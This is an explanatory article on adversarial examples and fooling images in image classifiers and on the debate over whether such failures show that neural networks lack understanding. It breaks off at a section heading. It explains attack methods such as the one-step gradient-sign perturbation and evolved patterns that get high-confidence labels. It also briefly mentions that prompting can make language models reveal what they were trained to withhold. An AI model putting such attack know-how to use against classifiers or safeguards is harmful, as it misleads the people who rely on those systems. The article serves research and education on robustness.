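# Fooling images and the argument over whether neural networks understand

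## What fooling images are and why they raise a question about understanding

Fooling images are pictures made to mislead image-recognition software. People see either nothing unusual in them or no object at all, while the software identifies a familiar object with very high confidence. The images became widely known in December 2013, around the time neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, began to match people on some standard tests of object recognition. Critics of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, have cited the images ever since as evidence that the networks do not understand what they see. Defenders dispute this inference, and the images also come up in arguments over whether AI could become catastrophically dangerous.

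### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high takes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a benchmark, the set has 1,000 labels, including several kinds of lizard and the remote control.

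A neural network computes this function in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The label with the largest percentage becomes the network's answer. Researchers call that percentage the network's confidence, and they mean only the number by it.

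Engineers start with random weights, run labelled pictures through the network, measure its error, called the loss, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They find these directions from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes the result as a map. Every possible picture is a point in an enormous space, and training divides that space into regions, each with one label. The learned borders only approximate the true ones, and an attacker uses pictures that fall between the two.

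### The photograph with a tiny change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture x that a classifier f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical search. The search succeeded for every network and every picture they tried. One set of altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet, the best-known network of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

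The team called these inputs adversarial examples, and the change added to the picture is the perturbation. (Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, later recalled coining the term, and in a 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he argued for widening it to any input that someone designs to cause a mistake. He also credited Battista Biggio and colleagues with similar attacks, which they published earlier in 2013.)

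The size of a perturbation alone does not explain its effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so heavy that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. It got none right when the digits had much fainter adversarial perturbations. The errors also carried over between networks, which researchers call transfer. The team split 60,000 training digits into halves, trained networks on each half, and made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half. After they enlarged the distortions somewhat, a differently built network trained on the same half misread 98% of the examples, and a network trained only on the other half misread 43%. Random noise of equal strength produced error rates under 3%. The weakness therefore could not be an accident of one training run, although transfer was well short of universal.

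### The pattern that means nothing

A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took the opposite approach in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that AlexNet would label with high confidence. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, picks one at random, mutates it and runs it through the network. If the mutated image scores higher for any label than the current best, it becomes the new best for that label. The team had hoped that recognisable objects would emerge, but they got wavy stripes, grids and patches of static. AlexNet classified the published examples as things like a starfish or a baseball with at least 99.6% confidence.

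The results depended on how the program encoded the pictures. When it mutated pixels one by one, producing something like television static, it mostly failed on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, and it had produced images that reached 99% for only 45 labels. When it mutated a small pattern-generating formula, which favours symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

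The fooling images also shared features with the objects named in their labels. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When a pattern repeated an element many times, deleting the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects, since a network that had learned the structure should be less confident about a picture with many rows of buttons. They also tried retraining networks with the fooling images under a new label. Fifteen rounds did not help a digit-reading network, but a single round cut an ImageNet network's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because computer-made patterns are easier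 to tell from photographs than from digits.

Their main hypothesis was that such a network learns the probability of a label given a picture, but not how probable the picture itself is, so it cannot detect that a striped pattern resembles nothing in its training set. An image far from every real photograph can still lie deep inside the region the network labels "starfish", and the deeper an image lies in a region, the more confident the network is.

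*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, compares the two papers. A network can give a completely different answer after a change too small for people to see, yet keep its answer when an image has changed so much that people recognise nothing in it. People and networks evidently differ greatly in which pictures they treat as the same.

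### Many small pushes in one direction

The discoverers had at first no good account of why this happens. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in extremely rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary pictures, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler, together with a recipe that needs only one step:

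η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The term ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, so it shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, and ε sets the size of the step. Every pixel value therefore changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. In the most famous case, the step was 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. It changed the network's classification from panda at 60% confidence to gibbon at 99%, according to figures Goodfellow gave in a later reply to critics.

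A made-up example shows how such small steps can do so much. Suppose a very simple classifier decides between "panda" and "gibbon" by multiplying each of 150,528 inputs by a weight and adding everything up, with a positive total meaning panda. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker move every input by 0.007. If each move has the sign that pushes the total down, the contributions never cancel:

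150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

A picture that scored +5, which the two-label version of the softmax converts to 99.3% confidence in "panda", now scores about −5.5, or 99.6% confidence in "gibbon". Now let the signs be random. About half the moves push up and half push down, and what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 0.03

The score goes from 5 to perhaps 4.97, too small a change to have any effect. Changes of the same size are nearly 400 times as effective when they are aligned with the weights. The number of inputs matters just as much. With the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit, the same weights and the same step would give an aligned shift of only 0.055. Similarly, Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, found that attackers who can alter only some of the inputs can still succeed,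 but need more effort as that share shrinks.

Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly to make them easy to train. Their best evidence was that the crude recipe works. They tested it on images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, setting ε to 0.25, which left the digits readable to people. One deep network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A plain linear classifier misread 99.9%, which counts against any explanation based on the depth or complexity of deep networks.

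The same reasoning applies to the meaningless patterns. A linear score keeps growing the further an input lies from the training data, so inputs far from that data get very high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit network, counted any answer above 50% confidence as an error, and got an error rate of 98.35%. They thought evolving the images was overkill, "or perhaps only needed on ImageNet", which fits how poorly static worked there. A network whose units respond only to inputs near a stored prototype made no such errors on the noise, but networks of that type generalise badly.

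The linear account also explains transfer, since networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights and so are weak in the same directions. But it did not settle the debate. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the account as generally accepted, then offers a rival. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the one-step method gives error rates of roughly 63–69% on ImageNet for values of ε from 2 to 32. If networks were linear over that whole range, a step sixteen times as large should raise the error rate much more. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still refers to the past decade's work on causes as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

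### Why a good test score had looked like understanding

Researchers measure a classifier by its accuracy, the share of correct answers on pictures it did not see in training. A network that gets new pictures right cannot simply have memorised the old ones. It must have learned something general, and for pictures of pandas the obvious candidate is the concept of a panda, meaning what all pandas have in common and gibbons lack. People also assumed, mostly without saying so, that a network that recognises a new panda in a new pose will recognise a panda picture from its training after a change nobody can see. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* describes it as a common belief that good generalisation and robustness go together, robustness being how far a model keeps giving right answers when someone alters its inputs.

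The weak point is that test pictures, though new, normally come from the same source as the training pictures. Many different rules can agree on nearly every picture from that source and disagree wildly elsewhere, so the test cannot distinguish them. It measures average performance on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Even on ordinary photographs, the comparison with people made the machines look better than they were. Goodfellow pointed out in his lecture that people do badly on ImageNet's more obscure labels, such as the dhole, a wild dog, and that a state-of-the-art system in 2018 labeled his phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag only as "material".

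Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the 2013 results that classifiers with excellent scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They wrote that the learning algorithms had instead built "a Potemkin village" (after the sham settlements that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great), which works on natural data but fails on inputs that rarely occur there. The remark covered simple linear classifiers too, though later writers often quote it against deep learning. Goodfellow and colleagues also objected to treating the flaw as specific to deep networks, and called its discovery "an opportunity to fix it". One candidate fix was adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

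The milder claim in the closing discussion is that being able to label the test data correctly "does not imply that our models truly understand the tasks". The experiments directly support this claim. They don't directly support the stronger claim that the networks have learned no true concepts, because a network might have learned part of a concept, or a different one that overlaps with it on photographs.

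### Understanding, humanlike understanding and trust

Nguyen and colleagues ended with one sentence covering the differences between human and machine recognition, doubts about how well networks generalise, and the danger of "costly exploits". Much of the later debate also mixes separate questions together.

Whether a network understands at all is the hardest question to settle with pictures. Fooling images count against understanding only if we assume that nothing that grasped a concept could fail in this way. The orange and blue of the false starfish suggest that the network had learned something about starfish, or at least about photographs of them, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as understanding.

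The images bear more directly on humanlike understanding, a grasp of things through concepts that people share and can apply to new cases. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) take the original discovery to show a limit to the analogy between human perception and what these systems do. *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay on the blog of the programming library Keras, says that deep learning models do not understand their input, "at least not in any human sense". That qualification matters because later experiments gave some researchers reason to think that networks learn something real which people do not use. The experiments studied non-robust features, patterns that help predict the right label on ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse.

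Whether a system can be trusted is a separate question from whether it understands. A barcode scanner is dependable at a till without understanding anything, and a border guard who understands what a passport is may still accept a good forgery. Whether a classifier is fit for a job depends on what inputs it will receive and whether anybody gains by misleading it, and invisible perturbations may be a poor guide to this. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate doesn't need to make the changes invisible, and can crop the picture or add a large border because viewers will not mind.

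## The critics' case that fooled networks do not understand

François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell are well-known critics of deep learning. Chollet is the software engineer who wrote Keras, Marcus is a psychologist at New York University, and Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. All three link trust to understanding. They argue that networks fail on unusual inputs because they don't grasp what the inputs are about, and that fooling images are part of the evidence. They reach similar conclusions through different arguments, some of which rely on fooling images much more than others.

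### A mapping from points to points

In his May 2017 Keras essay, Chollet describes each layer of a network as a simple movement of the points in the space of possible inputs. Together, the layers make one smooth transformation from inputs to answers, which he compares to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper one movement at a time. The transformation has to be smooth because training follows a gradient, and training can determine its shape only where there are plenty of examples.

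Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space, since almost any random set of pixel values looks like static. One can imagine them on a thin, folded sheet, called a manifold, with the training pictures as dots. Where the dots lie close together, the network can fill in sensible answers between them, which Chollet calls local generalization. People also have what he calls extreme generalization, the ability to handle new situations with little or no new data. His example is a moon landing, where a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, while people worked out the physics and needed only a few.

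Chollet's essay uses the panda to warn against projecting minds onto things, which people do so easily that a smiley face drawn on a rock makes the rock seem happy. When a program writes good captions for photographs, people conclude that it understands the photographs and are then surprised by its absurd captions. Chollet treats the network's mistaking a panda for a gibbon as evidence of brittleness and of a "deep difference" between the network's mapping and human perception. Engineers wanted a system that recognises pandas, but they trained one to do the much narrower task of matching training inputs to training labels, point by point.

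The altered panda is a difficulty for Chollet's account because it isn't far from the training data in any obvious sense. It differs far less from its original in pixel values than two ordinary panda photographs differ from each other, yet the network copes well with new photographs. The account works only if one measures closeness along the sheet. A new photograph is then a long way from the training examples but still on the sheet, while the altered panda is very near them but slightly off it, where no training example fixed the answer. This is a reasonable reading of the essay, but it assumes something about where adversarial examples lie that the panda alone doesn't establish.

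Chollet's essay also argues that human understanding of images, sounds and language comes from having a body and acting in the world. Models lack this experience, so in his view they learn only a sketch of the human concept, "like a dim image in a mirror". If he is right, this limit applies even to a network that nobody has managed to fool.

### Even numbers and odd ones

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, lists ten problems with the technique, and the ninth is that one cannot fully trust its answers. His examples are striped patterns that networks labelled as school buses, a parking sign covered in stickers that a captioning program described as a well-stocked refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. He traces these failures, and the networks' enormous need for data, to one fundamental problem that he had run into in 1997.

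That year he trained small networks on a very simple task, returning the number they received (f(x) = x). He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. The networks saw only even numbers in training, and he then tested them on both odd and even numbers. They correctly returned the even numbers from training and some they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network answered 14. Changing the settings or adding units or layers made no difference.

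The binary notation makes it easy to see why. Every even number ends in 0, so during training the input unit for the last digit was always off. Training changes each weight by

Δw = −η · δ · a

where η is the learning rate, δ the error signal at the unit that receives the connection, and a the activity of the unit that sends it. If a is always 0, Δw is always 0, and the weights leading out of that input unit keep the random values they started with. Meanwhile the correct last digit of the answer was 0 every time, so the last output unit learned to stay off whatever came in. When 15 arrives, as 1111, the network copies the first three digits and leaves the last one off. The result is 1110, which is 14.

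Marcus calls the region around the training examples the training space. His networks could interpolate inside it but not extrapolate beyond it. People, he argues, extrapolate with no apparent effort. Someone who hears that John "pilked" a football to Mary knows at once that John can also pilk Mary the football. In one of his studies, seven-month-old infants learned language-like rules from made-up words in two minutes.

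The experiment is clean, but it is worth being careful about what the mistake was. Nothing in the training set said what to do with a last digit of 1. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, which is 0" fit the even numbers equally well, and the networks ended up with the second rule. Nearly everyone would bet on the first. So the experiment is good evidence that a network's default guesses differ from a person's. (Marcus anticipated the reply that people have simply met odd numbers before. He first trained networks on odd numbers in a different context, and it didn't help.)

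The experiment explains fooling images made of meaningless patterns better than it explains the panda, because stripes and static are far from any photograph. The 1997 networks ignored a change that mattered, but the panda's network made the opposite error of reacting strongly to a change that did not. Marcus's principle indicates where to expect errors but not which errors to expect, so it does not easily explain transfer either. If the answer outside the training space is unsettled, separately trained networks should make different errors, yet Szegedy and colleagues found that one set of adversarial examples often misled several networks.

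Marcus points out in a footnote that networks made odd errors of this sort before deep learning. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince discussed a network that had learned English past tenses and turned "mail" into "membled" and "tour" into "toureder", errors that children rarely if ever make. That suggests the strangeness comes from how networks learn and has little to do with pictures.

### Lack of understanding as the cause

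Mitchell (2019) makes the boldest claim about cause, writing that despite their impressive performance, these programs do not understand their inputs or outputs "in any humanlike way", and that this lack makes them open to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks. Her article, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, first appeared in The New York Times in November 2018. Some of its examples are everyday slips. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed", and Google Translate used the French word for a writing pen in a sentence about a pig in a pen. Other programs fail when someone changes the lighting in a picture. She also describes deliberate attacks, such as stickers that make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign, or a recording that people hear as background music and a voice assistant treats as a command.

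In this form, the claim implies that attacks will keep succeeding until machines have something like common sense and flexible concepts. She doubts that larger networks and more data alone will provide these. A classifier that no attack could mislead but that plainly lacked common sense would disprove the claim.

Mitchell had already considered that possibility. A few weeks before the newspaper article appeared, she, Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song ran a three-day workshop at the Santa Fe Institute. They sent the thirty participants questions in advance, including whether a lack of understanding makes networks susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether anyone could defend against the attacks without giving the systems humanlike understanding. The workshop thus treated as an open question what the article later asserted. In her account of the meeting, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning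 in AI*, Mitchell (2020) says only that the lack "may underlie" the limits of current systems.

The participants also found "understanding" too vague to define, so they listed things that go with it in people and animals, including early knowledge of how objects behave, models of cause and effect, awareness of one's own thinking, and possibly a body. One of them suggested a test for the concept of jumping. A machine that has the concept should jump when told to, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and avoid hitting the ceiling. An image classifier can't attempt most of this. It clearly lacks humanlike understanding by this standard, and fooling images add fairly little to the case.

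Newspaper and magazine readers mostly saw a shorter version of the argument. Google researchers had designed a sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster. In Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, Marcus said such tricks work because "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole". A network might name a dog's breed, he said, without knowing that the person is walking the dog and not the reverse. The sticker is a slightly weak example, because it looks like a psychedelic toaster. The classifier chose it over the banana because it was more eye-catching, which is a less strange mistake than labeling a panda a gibbon.

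Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* also quotes him as saying that the study it describes shows "deep learning" isn't really that deep. The researchers pasted a picture of an elephant into a living-room scene that a network had read correctly. The network then called a chair a couch, stopped detecting a row of books, and labeled the elephant a chair or a sheep or missed it entirely. It got other objects wrong even when the elephant was far from them. In one way this is better evidence than the panda, because people can see the change and nobody had to calculate it pixel by pixel. But John Tsotsos, one of the researchers, explained the errors without mentioning understanding. Information in these networks passes only once from pixels to labels, so a feature anywhere can interfere with the answer about anything else. The network also can't take a second look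 at a confusing scene, and adding that ability would be a much smaller change than giving a machine an understanding of living rooms.

### The argument, step by step

None of the three critics sets the argument out formally. What they share comes to something like this:

1. A change that has nothing to do with a concept does not mislead anyone who grasps the concept.
2. Changes of that kind mislead neural networks.
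3. So neural networks do not grasp the concepts that their labels name.

People often conflate the claim that networks understand nothing with the weaker claim that they do not understand in the human sense. Chollet and Mitchell make the weaker claim.

The first step does not hold in general. People see faces in toast and clouds, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of a face. Someone can understand a concept and still misapply it, so the premise needs to specify which errors show a lack of understanding. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio offered a way to do this in a 2019 *Nature* feature, which the website Portside reprinted as *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*. When a network mistakes a doctored picture of a lion for a library, he said, people still see the lion because their mental model of it rests on high-level features such as the ears, tail and mane.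 A change that leaves those features in place gives people no reason to change their minds.

This makes the first premise much more plausible, but it also turns the premise into a description of how people hold the concept of a lion. The argument then supports only the hedged conclusion, that networks do not hold the concept in the way people do. To reach the strong conclusion, a critic has to add that the human way is the only way to hold it, which no fooling image can show.

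The second step has the most evidence behind it, but "mislead" covers two different situations. The panda is a worst case that the attackers calculated from the network's own gradient, and nobody can do the same to a person. The elephant and the change of lighting escape this objection because they need no such calculation. But errors of that sort are a matter of frequency, and better training may make them rarer, so the premise weakens to "networks are misled more easily than people", which is no longer a difference in kind.

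The third step assumes that only a missing concept could cause such failures. Tsotsos's one-way flow of information is another possible cause, and so is the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed, which also affects simple classifiers that nobody credits with concepts. If either is the real cause, an engineer could remove the weakness without teaching the network anything about pandas. An answer to the workshop's question about defences would therefore come close to deciding whether networks can be fooled because they don't understand or because of a separate fault.

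It also matters what the network supposedly fails to understand. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 article in a cognitive science journal, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, but leaves open which account of that relation is right. Among the critics, Chollet means the task, Marcus the whole scene with its causes and purposes, and Mitchell the situations that people experience. A classifier may understand well which patterns go with which labels in photographs without understanding any of these targets.

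Some critics explicitly defend the strong conclusion. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) reproduce the panda example and infer that the model has learned spurious correlations and does not understand what being a panda means. They wrongly describe the perturbation as white noise, which matters because random noise of that strength has almost no effect. More importantly, they grant in the same passage that training can make networks more resistant to attacks, but they do not change their verdict. They hold that understanding requires a subject that inwardly grasps a meaning. On that definition, a perfectly robust network would understand no more than a fragile one, so the panda illustrates their view but cannot be evidence for it.

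Jeff Clune, who helped make the fooling images, drew a different lesson from them in Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015). He said that different networks largely classify the same things as school buses, including many that no person would call a school bus. In the same article Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, recalls pointing an unrelated phone app at the wavy lines that Clune's network had labelled a starfish. The app also labelled them a starfish, even though the angle and lighting were different and the shot included some of the surrounding paper. This suggests that the two programs have something in common.

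The fooling images support the remaining, hedged conclusion well. Chollet and Mitchell think it is worth stating because people forget it when a program performs well. It might still seem too weak to mention, since hardly anyone claimed that AlexNet knew pandas the way a zookeeper does.

### What Chollet and Mitchell argue now

The 2025 edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, repeats the panda passage almost word for word, now alongside failures of large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. Chollet reports that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the familiar trick question compares one kilo of each. He also cites a riddle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1. Models tended to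 get it right with the numbers that are common online and wrong with others. Chollet applies the first premise to text by asking how far models understand something if simple rewordings can break that understanding.

These examples have an advantage over the panda, because anyone with a keyboard can reproduce them and judge what the change should have meant. But the steel and feathers example resembles Marcus's odd numbers, in that the model ignored a difference that mattered, as if the "ten" were a digit that had always been 0. Such examples also go out of date quickly. The book describes companies patching the prompts one by one, although Chollet says that small changes to the wording made the models fail again.

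Chollet's larger concession concerns unfamiliar problems. In 2017 he held that networks could manage only local generalization, and in 2019 he released ARC-AGI to test for generalization beyond that. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a rule unique to that puzzle, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, the scores of basic language models rose from 0% to only about 10% as the models grew roughly 50,000-fold. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 76% at about $200 a task and 88% at over $20,000 a task. Chollet writes that o3 was the first AI model to show "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", by which he means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

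Chollet doesn't think o3's success refutes what he said about networks. He says o3 succeeded because it could adapt during the test, which ordinary networks with fixed weights can't do. He also objected that it used enormous amounts of computing and failed puzzles people find easy. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he calls the original ARC-AGI the simplest possible check for fluid intelligence, so passing it shows only that a system has some. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) still maintained that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

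Chollet and his colleagues kept making the test harder. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in a public competition reached 24% on the second version. The third version puts the solver in unfamiliar turn-based games, where it has to explore and work out the goal for itself. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, published results for a new OpenAI model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the games' mechanics as compact logical rules.

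These results are hard to reconcile with the 2017 claim that networks can adapt only to situations very close to past data, unless test-time reasoning counts as an addition to deep learning, as it does for Chollet. They are even harder to reconcile with *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020), a discussion of Marcus's paper that calls the networks' failure to extrapolate "absolute". The results don't show that such a system would correctly classify a doctored panda, because ARC-AGI doesn't test for that. But they weaken the connection the 2017 essay made between being easy to fool and being unable to handle anything new, which it treated as two signs of the same lack. A system that mastered new games but was still fooled by a tiny perturbation would have only the first weakness.

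Mitchell's case has moved further from images. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she acknowledges that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she thinks they lack consistency. They answer a question well in one wording and badly in another that people would treat as equivalent, they summarise books that don't exist, and clever prompting gets them to reveal what their makers trained them to withhold.

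Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added pointless details to school arithmetic problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, five of them a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. This example illustrates the second premise more clearly than the panda does, since anyone who can do the sum can see that the added words don't change the answer.

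Her conclusion is hedged. Whatever models of the world these systems may have, she writes, they "are not like ours". She no longer needs to claim that attacks succeed because the systems don't understand. Much of her explanation, like the second argument in Chollet's early essay, is that they lack a body, curiosity and a stake in the consequences. She recommends copying psychologists who study babies and animals, who design careful control experiments before crediting a subject with a concept. She mentions a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. Her own comparison with people would need a control too, because irrelevant details in word problems mislead many schoolchildren. The kiwi result needs a group of people taking the same altered test.

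## The defenders' case that the flaw is general and repairable

Researchers who defended deep learning against this criticism argued that other kinds of software have the same weakness, that its cause is mundane, that fooling images rarely occur by accident, and that better training makes networks harder to fool. They seldom claimed that networks understand pictures. All four points could be true of a network that understands nothing, so it matters how much each one weakens the critics' case.

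### Two blog posts and a list of myths

Much of the defence developed on KDnuggets, a website for data scientists. In June 2014 Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University, summarised the discovery of adversarial examples there in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* The discoverers had written that such inputs are too improbable to appear often in a test set. Bi replied that "rare" does not mean never, and asked readers to imagine the same blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking. Bi also wondered whether similar images could fool the human brain.

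By early 2015 the meaningless patterns had also made news, and Zachary Lipton, a PhD student at the University of California, San Diego, thought the press had exaggerated. In *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, published on KDnuggets, he did not dispute the research but argued that nearly all machine learning has the flaws that reporters attributed to deep learning. He wrote that the results were shocking only given "an unrealistic expectation that modern feed-forward neural networks exhibit human-like cognition".

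Mitchell's claim, in its hedged form, is that networks do not understand their inputs in any humanlike way. Lipton agrees, and thinks nobody should have expected otherwise. He also grants that the fooling images are useful for distinguishing the abilities of networks from those of people, since networks had come to rival people at recognising objects. The remaining dispute is over whether the lack of humanlike understanding explains the errors.

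Yoshua Bengio and Ian Goodfellow commented on Lipton's post. The site's editor, Gregory Piatetsky, thought the discussion was getting lost in the comments and asked Goodfellow to expand on his remarks. Goodfellow responded with a list of eight myths about adversarial examples and a correction to each, some of which contradicted Lipton.

### Other models fail too

Lipton's main example is logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to classify things. Like the made-up panda classifier, it adds up weighted inputs to get a score s, which a formula then converts into a probability:

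p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Lipton imagines a model of this kind with thousands of features, at least one of which is a number that can get very large. Suppose it is a spam filter (the figures here are invented). A message scores 4, so the filter puts the probability of spam at 98.2%. One feature counts the characters in a part of the message that mail programs never display, and its weight is −0.01. The spammer adds 1,000 hidden characters:

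s = 4 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −6

The probability of spam falls to about 0.25%, although the message looks the same to its recipient and every other feature is unchanged. Lipton also points out that if a feature has a very large weight, a small change to it is enough. With a weight of −50, raising the feature by 0.2 takes off the same 10 points.

As Lipton says, the parallel with images is imperfect, because pixel values have a limited range. In the made-up panda classifier, where every weight was +0.01 or −0.01, changing one value from 0 to 1 would move the score by only 0.01, so an attacker has to change many values at once. The spam case is also less strange than the panda, since anyone who looked at the altered feature would see the change. The digit experiment, in which a plain linear classifier misread 99.9% of the altered images, is better evidence for Lipton's point than his spam example.

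His next case is a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Changing the answer to one question can send the input down the wrong branch at the last step. But whether that counts as fooling the tree depends on the question. If the question is whether an animal has feathers, a different answer should change the label.

Goodfellow went further than Lipton and reported that his team had produced adversarial examples for every model they had tested, including nearest neighbour, a method that stores the training examples and gives a new input the label of the one it most resembles. A few months earlier, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* had proposed trying the attack on a support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said that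 adversarial examples often carry over between entirely different methods, including support vector machines and decision trees.

The same notes record a suggestion from David Choi, who was in the audience, that the weakness might come with any input made of very many numbers. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a solid body lies close to its surface. For a ball, the share of the volume in the outermost 1% of the radius is

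1 − 0.99^d

where d is the number of dimensions. That is 3% for an ordinary ball and 99.96% for d = 784, the size of a small handwritten digit. If a label's region is anything like a ball, then almost every point in it is a short step from the border. Real photographs do not spread evenly through such regions, so the calculation is only suggestive. It also can't make errors inevitable for everything that sees, because human vision works with a huge number of inputs as well and copes with the altered panda.

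The generality of the flaw does count against one use of fooling images, which is to show that deep learning is worse than its alternatives. This is a little awkward for Marcus, who wants to combine networks with symbol manipulation, meaning programs that work with explicit rules. A decision tree is a set of explicit rules, and it has the weakness too. (A tree whose questions are about single pixels is probably not what he has in mind.)

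Finding the same flaw in many methods doesn't show that any of them understand, however. Nobody thinks that a nearest-neighbour program has the concept of a panda. A critic who believes that all these methods match patterns without understanding would expect all of them to fail. Lipton's own last example supports this critic. A topic model sorts documents by subject, and he notes that one could use a real document to build a meaningless jumble of words that seems to get the same topics. This is true because typical topic models count words and ignore their order, so they can't tell an article from the same words shuffled. Most people would take that as a good demonstration that a topic model does not understand articles.

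The pattern therefore fits either a missing concept or a shared technical feature such as near-linearity. If people, who plainly understand pictures, fell for the same tricks, that would favour the technical explanation.

In 2015, however, Goodfellow denied that adversarial examples fool people. He called it a myth that nobody knows whether the brain makes similar mistakes. He reasoned that adversarial examples carry over between models that do the same task, so if brains made the same kind of mistake, the doctored panda would fool us too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because only some adversarial examples carried over even between similar networks, and a brain might have its own that nobody can compute without access to its "weights". Later experiments on people tested the question directly. But if Goodfellow was right, the defenders had given up people as their best potential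 example of something that understands and is still easy to fool.

He did not want human vision to be the final standard either. In the 2018 lecture he defines an adversarial example as an input that causes incorrect behaviour, and says that people are only the best available approximation to the right answer for images. He adds that a machine would ideally be harder to fool than a person. On this view, researchers could fix a network's errors without making it see as people do, so "humanlike" would be the wrong goal.

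### Too much linearity

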